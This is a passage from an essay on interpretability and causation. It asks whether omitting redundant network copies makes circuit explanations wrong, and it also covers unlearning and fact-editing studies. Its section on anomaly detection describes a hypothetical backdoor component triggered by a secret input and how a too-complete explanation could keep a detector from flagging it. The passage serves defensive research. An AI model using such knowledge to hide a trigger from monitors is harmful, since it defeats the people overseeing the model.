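   - if $X$ keeps its value $x$, $E$ still happens when any part of $W$ is set to $w'$, even if any part of $Z$ is held at its actual values.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

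To show that $g_1$ is a cause of the yes, let $W$ contain $g_2$ and $g_3$, and set both to 0. The output now depends on $g_1$, because there are three yes votes when $g_1$ is 1 and only two when it is 0. If only one of $g_2$ and $g_3$ is changed, or neither, the output is still yes when $g_1$ is 1. The same argument works for every copy.

Halpern's 2015 version allows holding $W$ only at its actual values. Overwriting $g_1$ then leaves four yes votes, and overwriting two copies leaves three. Overwriting three copies prevents the yes. The causes are therefore the ten sets of three copies, and each copy is only part of a cause. This version applies the but-for test to groups and excludes groups larger than necessary.

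Halpern sees merit in both versions. When either of two fires would have been enough on its own, the earlier version calls each one a cause, as people tend to. The later version distinguishes this case from one where both fires were needed. He adds that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in the later version, and that he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right.

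When voters have more than two options, the earlier definition can also, oddly, count a losing candidate's supporters as causes of the winner's victory. Suppose A beats B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. If eight of A's voters switched to C, A would lead C by 9 to 8, and a supporter of B could then produce a tie by switching to C. The earlier definition therefore counts B's supporters as causes. The 2015 version excludes them because nobody actually voted for C. In a network whose copies choose among several answers, the earlier definition could likewise count copies that chose a wrong answer as causes of the right one.

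Holding variables at their actual values also separates copies from backups. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause acts and thereby stops another from acting. In the standard example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. If a backup outputs 0 while the main component works, a researcher can hold the backup at 0 and switch the main component off. The output then changes, so the main component is a cause by itself, and the backup is not part of any cause. Researchers do much the same when they measure an attention head's direct effect with later components frozen.

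The result can depend on which variables the model contains. Suppose the last node of the voting network used three detectors, for exactly three, exactly four and exactly five yes votes, and answered yes if any of them fired. On a yes input, only the third fires. If we hold the first two at 0 and overwrite $g_1$, the third doesn't fire either, and the output becomes no. In this model, each copy is a full cause under the 2015 definition. Halpern defends this kind of result, arguing that including such variables shows an interest in how the effect came about. Researchers can investigate whether a trained network has such detectors.

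A refinement by Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock ignores contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened. Exact copies never disagree, so a ranking of normality based on their values would treat every mixed vote as abnormal. Changing all five copies together is then the only way to prevent the yes, so the whole group is the single cause. The same holds for the average. The copies can therefore be treated as one variable, as in the merged explanation under causal abstraction, but only if we judge that disagreement between them doesn't matter.

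A copy can also be a cause of the output and still be left out of an explanation. Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), define an explanation as a set of values that guarantees the effect in every situation under consideration, includes part of an actual cause, and has no unnecessary members. They apply this definition to the pixels an image classifier receives, not to its internal parts. Applied to the vote over all inputs, the definition makes any three copies an explanation of the yes but rules out the full set of five, because two are unnecessary. For an average of exactly 1, an explanation must include all five.

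### How much each copy contributed

Chockler and Halpern's 2004 paper replaces the yes/no question with a degree of responsibility. If at least $k$ other variables must change before the effect depends on C, then C's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

and it is 0 if C is not a cause. The measure uses the older kind of definition, which allows such changes. A voting copy becomes decisive after two others change, so its degree is 1/3. For each voter in an 11–0 election it is 1/6, and for each winning voter in a 6–5 election it is 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

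The Shapley value, which gave every copy one fifth of the credit in the previous section, comes from game theory and divides the output itself among the copies. Let $V(S)$ be the output when only the copies in $S$ work and the rest are set to 0. In the form Zheng and Raskutti use, copy $j$ of five receives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{1}{5}\binom{4}{|S|}^{-1}\big(V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S)\big),$$

where the sum runs over every set $S$ of the other four copies. In the vote, adding a copy changes the output only when exactly two others are already working. There are six such pairs, each with a weight of 1/30, so the copy receives 1/5. In the average, adding a copy always raises the output by 1/5, so it receives 1/5 again.

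| Combining rule | Is each copy a but-for cause? | Copies in a smallest sufficient set | Copies in a cause (2015 definition) | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, output exactly 1 | Yes | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| OR | No | 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Majority vote | No | 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| AND | Yes | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |

The table is for a yes input. On a no input, the OR and AND rows swap, because changing any one copy's output to 1 would change an OR's answer. Someone explaining how an OR behaves on all inputs therefore has a but-for reason to include every copy. There is no such reason for a majority vote on either kind of input.

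Responsibility is low when a system tolerates failures, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance. A degree of responsibility of 1/3 means that any two failures would leave the result of the vote unchanged.

With imperfect copies, each copy's degree of responsibility varies from input to input. A copy on the winning side has a degree of 1/3 in a 5–0 vote, 1/2 in a 4–1 vote and 1 in a 3–2 vote, and a copy on the losing side has a degree of 0. If each copy is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a copy's average degree over inputs is about 0.43. Chockler and Halpern use a similar average to define the blame of an agent who is unsure what situation they are in.

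Degree of responsibility can be misleading when copies have unequal weights, because it counts how many variables must change, regardless of how large they are. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes one voter who controls 1,000 votes and may split them, and another who controls a single vote. The second voter still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the first could split the 1,000 votes so that the single vote is decisive. A copy with a tiny outgoing weight could likewise score high in a network where other activations can take any value.

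### Mueller's argument about interpretability

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has adopted the counterfactual theory of causation and its weaknesses. The usual experiment changes one component's activation and measures the effect on the output, which is a but-for test. If two neurons can each drive a third close to its maximum, removing either one alone has little effect, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters. Mueller expects researchers to miss causes this way often, because trained networks are highly redundant. People can often prune them heavily without losing much performance.

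He rejects the reply that missing a few components is acceptable, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the missing components a biased sample. He also answers the objection that effects in neural networks are continuous, so a partial cause would still show up. Researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, which turns a continuous measure into a yes/no one. If the output is the average of 100 copies, for instance, each copy moves it by 0.01. A threshold of 0.02 would exclude every copy, although together they determine the output completely.

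When a component has a backup, ablation finds the main component only if the backup compensates partially, as it did in the language models discussed earlier, or if the researcher freezes the backup. Mueller says that simple ablation would find the main component and miss the backup. But in the case he describes, the backup takes over completely, so ablating the main component wouldn't change the output and the experiment would miss both.

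Mueller makes several proposals:

- Researchers should test components in both directions, by ablating them when they are active and by activating them when they are not.
- They should use more varied inputs and measures, so that components with similar effects on one dataset have a chance to differ on another.
- They should intervene on combinations of components, with a greedy search where there are too many to test.
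- They should build small networks with known redundant causes and use them to develop better methods.

The first proposal resembles combining noising with denoising, which is enough for an OR or an AND but not for the five-copy vote. Varied inputs help if the copies are imperfect. If each copy is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the vote splits 3–2 on about a quarter of inputs, and on those inputs each copy in the majority is a but-for cause of the output. No dataset helps with exact copies, because they always vote the same way.

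The remaining option is to ablate copies in combination. Setting three copies to zero at once changes the vote, and if no two of them would have changed it, the three together are a cause in Halpern's 2015 sense. Finding such a set is difficult because GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 487,344 sets of three. If eleven of the heads voted, a researcher would have to search sets of six, of which there are about 11 billion. A greedy search avoids most of these sets, but, as in completeness tests, the first removals don't show which head to remove next.

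Joint ablation is still a counterfactual method, so its success doesn't count against the counterfactual theory. Mueller concludes that the theory is adequate if researchers interpret it correctly. He considers accounts in Mackie's tradition, some of which deal explicitly with overdetermination, but doubts that they could separate causes from strong correlations in practice. This doubt applies less to networks than to observational data, because a researcher can set a group of copies to chosen values and test directly whether they are sufficient to produce the output.

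It is less clear how often the problem arises. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thought the effects of components that do the same thing would usually add up, so each component would remain detectable. Chen and colleagues later found OR gates in GPT-2 small, which are some evidence of overdetermination, though the components in these gates need not be copies.

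### When a part belongs to a mechanism

A circuit is supposed to contain the parts of a mechanism, and philosophers of science have a separate literature on what makes something such a part. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a criterion called mutual manipulability. A component's activity is relevant to what a whole system does if:

- the component is part of the system;
- some suitable intervention on the component's activity changes what the whole does;
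- some suitable intervention on what the whole does changes the component's activity.

Neuroscientists can test the second condition by damaging a brain region and watching for a change in behaviour, and the third by recording from the region while someone does a task. The corresponding experiments on a network are ablating a node and recording its activation on different inputs.

An averaged copy passes both of Craver's tests, because changing the copy changes the output and changing the input changes the copy. A voting copy passes only the second. Switching from a yes input to a no input changes its value, but changing its value alone doesn't change the answer. Craver treats a part as irrelevant when it fails both tests, so his criterion counts a voting copy as neither relevant nor irrelevant. A backup that is inactive on ordinary inputs can fail both.

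Craver qualified the second condition to allow for redundancy. Intervening on a component should change the whole once other interventions have removed the contribution of the redundant parts. This resembles Wang and colleagues' minimality test, and the result again depends on how many copies are removed. $g_1$ decides the vote when two of the other four copies are set to 0, but not when all four are. A backup that normally does nothing also meets the qualified condition, because intervening on it changes the whole once the main component is gone.

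Other philosophers have replaced the criterion with one modelled on Mackie's. In "Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance" (2011), Mark Couch defines a relevant component as an insufficient but nonredundant part of a mechanism that is unnecessary but sufficient for the system's capacity. Jens Harbecke had proposed a related account in 2010, based on minimal sufficient conditions. All five voting copies qualify, since each is a nonredundant part of some trio that is sufficient when combined with the final node. To exclude a silent backup, such an account must also require that the parts were active on that occasion, as Wright's test does.

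Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised a different objection in 2016. They argued that nobody can intervene on a whole system's behaviour without also intervening on its parts, so the third condition cannot be an ordinary causal test. In response, Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich revised the account again in 2021. They treated paired experiments as evidence for relevance and took relevance itself to be causal betweenness, meaning that a component belongs to the mechanism if it lies on a causal path from the mechanism's input to its output.

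In the five-copy vote, it is uncontroversial that the input causes each copy's output, because a "no" input would have made each copy output 0. Whether each copy causes the final output depends on the definition of a cause. No single copy is a cause under the but-for test, but each one is under Wright's test and Halpern and Pearl's earlier definition. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, only three copies taken together are a cause.

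## Whether omitting a copy makes a mechanistic claim false

Theories of causation disagree about whether a single voting copy causes the output. Researchers who publish a circuit usually make simpler claims about it, and omitting a copy makes only some of these claims false.

### Four claims about a circuit

Suppose a researcher finds $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ in the five-copy network and misses the other two copies. The researcher might then make any of these claims:

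| Claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Method | The network answers by computing $g$. |
| Component | $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ carry out this computation. |
| Exclusivity | Only $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ carry it out. |
| Removal | Removing $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ removes the ability to answer. |

The method claim is true however many copies the network has. It would become false if the researcher added that the network computes $g$ only three times. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports a method claim about trained networks, because the circuits it compared had different connections but did much the same work. If the copies make errors, however, the method claim should also say that the copies vote, which makes the network more accurate than any one copy.

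The component claim is also true, since each of the three copies computes $g$ and passes on the result. Readers can easily confuse it with the stronger claim that the three copies are enough. Three are enough for a majority vote but not for an average, because ablating the other two changes the average. Chang and Bergen add that removing a circuit from the full network can't show that the circuit is enough, because the circuit may rely on steps that other components perform.

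The exclusivity claim is false under every combining rule. The researcher could discover this without ablating anything, by recording $g_4$ on ordinary inputs and noticing that it always matches $g_1$. A similar mistake is to search for a circuit on inputs with rare words and conclude that the network has a special circuit for them, when the search has only returned one of several interchangeable circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this "phantom specialization".

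Whether the removal claim is true depends on the combining rule and the ablation. The next table, calculated by hand, shows the network's accuracy with the three named copies ablated. Ablating all five copies would leave accuracy at 50 percent in every case, so 50 percent means the ability appears to be gone.

| Combining rule | Named copies set to zero | Named copies given values from one shared random input |
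|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50% | 50% |
| OR | 100% | 75% |
| AND | 50% | 75% |

For the vote, the removal claim passes both tests even though the exclusivity claim is false. For an average, setting the three copies to zero leaves an output of 0.4 on yes inputs and 0 on no inputs, so anyone reading the output can still tell yes inputs from no inputs.

A silent backup can have the opposite effect. If one component performs the whole computation on ordinary inputs and a backup takes over when that component fails, the exclusivity claim is true of ordinary runs but the removal claim is false.

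In Redwood Research's format, leaving out a node counts as claiming that it doesn't matter. This claim is true of $g_4$ and $g_5$ in the vote, as long as the three named copies are working, but false in the average.

### The argument that omitted copies are missing mechanisms

Wang and colleagues' reason for including both circuits of their imagined model leads to this argument:

1. An explanation of a behaviour should include everything the network uses to produce it.
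2. The network uses every copy.
3. Therefore, an explanation that leaves out some of the copies is incomplete.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the explanation is incomplete. The method and component claims can still be true.

Philosophers have debated whether more detail always improves an explanation, a question close to the first premise. Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, discusses Elliott Sober's argument that lower-level detail never makes an explanation worse. A smoker may not want to hear which chemicals in the smoke cause cancer, but the chemicals still help explain the cancer. At worst, in Sober's view, an explanation that includes them "explains too much".

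Ross objects that Sober considers single events, whereas many explanations are about a type of event. Different cigarettes may contain different carcinogens, so an explanation that names one chemical covers fewer cases of cancer than one that names smoking. She argues that the less detailed explanation can be objectively better for explaining the general pattern.

Imperfect voting copies show the same difference. If $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_4$ output yes on one input and the other two output no, naming those three explains that answer. On another input, a different three might decide the vote. The general explanation is that the network answers yes whenever at least three of its five copies do. This explanation includes the number of copies and the combining rule, but it can omit each copy's location.

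Whether the second premise is true depends on what "uses" means. In an average, the network uses every copy in any ordinary sense, because overwriting any one of them changes the output. A vote is harder to judge:

- If the network uses whatever its last node reads, it uses all five copies. But it would also use a component whose value the last node multiplies by zero.
- If the network uses only those components whose individual removal would change the output, it uses none of the copies, although it couldn't answer without them.
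- If the network uses every member of any smallest group that can settle the vote, it uses all five copies and excludes the component multiplied by zero.

The last meaning makes the second premise true but the first less convincing. Someone could agree that the network uses five copies in this sense and still see no need to name more than three, since three are enough to decide every vote.

The second premise can fail when there are backups. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how language models recall facts such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They looked for small sets of layers that were enough to process the name, while feeding the skipped layers activations from a different person's name. They then repeated the search but allowed the processing to finish in later layers.

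The second search found a different path for 80.1 percent of the facts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 82.7 percent in Qwen3 8B. These alternatives were not copies of the original paths. In LLaMA, they averaged 9.5 steps rather than 5.9 and ended around layer 14 rather than layer 5. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the start of one path to the end of the other still produced the right answer.

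Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models use the deeper layers in this way on an ordinary run, or whether the alternative paths are leftovers from training. If they are leftovers, an explanation of ordinary recall can omit them without leaving out anything the model uses. The claim that only the original path can produce the fact would still be false.

### The argument that a second copy may not matter

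Erik Jenner gives a personal view in the discussion that ends the 2023 comparison of methods. He says it isn't obvious that an explanation needs a second copy if we only want to explain how a network behaves on a given set of inputs and don't plan to intervene on it.

This argument is strongest when the copies are exact. Once an explanation includes $g_1$, adding the other copies doesn't change its predictions unless someone changes $g_1$ but not the others, which never happens on an ordinary run.

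One reply is that parts can agree on every input a researcher has tried and disagree on others. Suppose a network decides whether a product review is positive by a majority vote of five copies, two that use the star rating and three that use the wording. If these always agree in the researcher's data, an explanation that includes only the two star-rating copies and one wording copy will match the network on that data. But if a new review has five stars and hostile wording, the explanation's majority is positive, two to one, while the network's is negative, three to two.

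More data of the same kind offers only limited protection. If two parts agree on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be about 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3 percent of such inputs, but we learn nothing about whether they agree on a kind of review that never appeared in the data. The reply fails, though, if the researcher can show from the weights that the copies compute the same function on every possible input.

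Another reply is that omitted near-copies can affect the network's accuracy even on familiar inputs. This is a reason to include near-copies in an explanation of accuracy, but it isn't a reason to include exact copies.

Jenner also questions the value of stricter tests. A researcher could accept an explanation only if it passes every method's test, or apply full causal abstraction to an expanded graph in which shared nodes appear several times. Either rule would make acceptable explanations harder to find, and might make them larger because they would have to include more of the network. He hopes stricter tests would help explanations hold on unfamiliar inputs, but says nobody really knows how much.

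The extra size need not be a serious problem when the added parts are copies. An explanation of a vote among 101 copies can describe $g$ once, state the majority rule and list the 101 locations. Finding and checking those locations may still take a lot of work, which may not help a researcher who only wants to predict the network's behavior on familiar inputs.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

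Méloux and colleagues suggest that stating an explanation's practical goal helps clarify what people should expect from it. If the goal is to predict the network's behavior on new inputs, the important question is whether the copies would still agree on those inputs.

The method claim is enough if they would, but if they might not, the researcher needs to know what each part responds to and how the network combines the results. In the review example, the researcher would need to know that three of the five copies depend on wording to predict the network's answer.

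Researchers can check directly, without ablating anything, by recording the suspected copies on deliberately unusual inputs, such as reviews whose ratings and wording conflict. Jenner sees no obvious reason to prefer any one of the intervention-based tests for predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

### Editing or removing an ability

An omitted copy matters most to someone who wants to remove an ability. If an engineer zeroes the three named copies in the voting network, the ability appears to be gone. But $g_4$ and $g_5$ still compute $g$, and lowering the requirement from three yes votes to two would restore every correct answer. If the network used an OR instead of a vote, it would keep answering correctly even with the three copies zeroed.

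*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports something like this OR in language models: separate sets of neurons can store the same fact, and at least one set must be active for the model to get the fact right. It calls them degenerate knowledge neurons, after a similar phenomenon in biological neural networks, but says the sets are not merely redundant. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends the idea from pairs of neurons to larger connected groups.

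*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) shows how attempts to remove stored information can go wrong. It tests two methods, NeMo and Wanda, on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator that had memorised some of its training images almost exactly. Both methods look for the neurons or weights responsible for a memorised image and prune them (set them to zero).

To check whether the images were really gone, the researchers searched for other inputs that would produce them. They started from the numerical encoding of each image's caption and adjusted it in 50 steps. They counted an image as still memorised if at least one of ten generated pictures closely matched it.

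| Pruning method | Images reproduced from their captions | Images reproduced from the searched inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | Not reported |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |

The same search almost never reproduced images that the model had not memorised, so the search alone does not explain the matches. After five rounds of running NeMo again on the newly found inputs, the search still recovered 99 percent of the images. Pruning 10 percent of the weights with Wanda, instead of 1 percent, reduced the recovery rate to 1 percent but made the model's pictures much worse. Wanda also chose different weights when given different inputs for the same image, with an overlap below 60 percent in most layers.

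Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success when they stopped trying to locate the memory and instead retrained all the model's weights to produce similar but different pictures from the searched inputs. This reduced the rate to 2 percent without harming image quality.

These results fit an OR in which any of several routes can produce the image, but they don't prove that the model stores several copies of it. The routes might all lead to one stored copy that the pruning never reached. Either way, the pruned weights were not the only ones that could produce the image.

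Edits to facts in language models can also leave the original information behind. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT replace a fact by changing weights in one or a few layers. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask to undo many such edits by deleting some of the changed layer's weights, then tested it on edits not used in training. With the mask, GPT-2 XL ranked the original fact above the new one after 82 percent of ROME edits and 74 percent of MEMIT edits, compared with 0.2 and 7.2 percent without it.

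Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the original fact by making later attention layers focus too strongly on the new signal. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98 to 38 percent. They suggest that redundant pathways still carry the original fact. But the mask leaves most of the edited layer's weights in place, so the fact could survive in that layer without a copy in another.

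In both experiments, nobody knew beforehand where the model stored the information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained language models on invented people's personal details and divided the people into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5 percent of the eligible weights.

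They then tested whether unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget particular information, changed the right weights. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored only 0.515, although the model's outputs suggested that it had forgotten almost as much as with a method that was given the right location. That method scored 0.915.

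The researchers next trained the models briefly on other people's details and tried to extract the forgotten ones. Models treated with the informed method leaked the fewest email addresses, but for numerical details such as phone numbers, the best ordinary method worked equally well. Boglioni and colleagues did not test duplicate storage, but their results show that a method can appear, from a model's outputs, to have removed information when it has mostly missed the weights that hold it.

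The choice of test inputs also matters. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that knowledge erased in one language often remains accessible in others. Anyone who needs to remove information permanently should therefore test with different inputs and after further training before claiming it is gone. Jenner agrees that a plan to edit activations is a strong reason to test how interventions affect the final output.

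### Detecting unusual mechanisms

An explanation can be too complete for some purposes, such as mechanistic anomaly detection. In this method, a researcher learns an explanation of how a network handles normal inputs, then checks whether the explanation holds on each new input. If it doesn't, the network may have reached its answer in an unusual way.

Suppose the five-copy network has an extra component that does nothing on normal inputs but forces a yes when a secret trigger appears. An explanation that leaves out this component will fail when the trigger appears, so the detector will raise an alarm. A strict criterion might require the explanation to include the component because intervening on it changes the output. The explanation would then predict the forced yes correctly and the detector would not raise an alarm, a problem Jenner warns about.

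Leaving out ordinary near-copies causes a different problem, false alarms. In the earlier example of five copies, each right 80 percent of the time, a detector based on the majority of three would raise a false alarm on 7.7 percent of inputs. It would work better if its explanation included every copy active on normal inputs and excluded the component that responds only to the trigger.

The number of copies can be useful evidence. In a comment on the comparison by Jenner and his coauthors, one reader mentions a thought experiment in which several sensors monitor a diamond, and suggests that a detector might use the fact that a single representation of the diamond feeds all the sensors. If a researcher redrew the network with a separate representation of the diamond for each sensor, the explanation would leave out that fact.

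### What a paper should state

A paper about a circuit should say which of the four claims it makes. If the network may contain copies, readers also need to know:

- how many copies the researchers found, and how they searched for others
- how the network combines the copies, or that the researchers don't know
- which ablation they used, including whether the ablated parts received values from the same input
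- whether they ablated parts together, and how large the groups were.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* is a good example of how to report a search for backups, because it states what the search could have missed. The researchers also repeated the search after removing only the circuit's 20 most important connections, and again found no strong, compact backup.

Joint ablations can also show that an explanation has left out copies. Suppose a researcher finds three exact copies and believes that the network takes a majority vote among them. If these are the only copies, giving any two of them values from one shared random input should reduce accuracy to 50 percent. In the five-copy network, accuracy stays at 100 percent until the researcher replaces a third copy. For a vote among an odd number of exact copies, if the researcher must replace at least $k$ to break it, the network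 has $2k - 1$ copies. Here $k$ is 3, so the network has five copies and the researcher has missed two.
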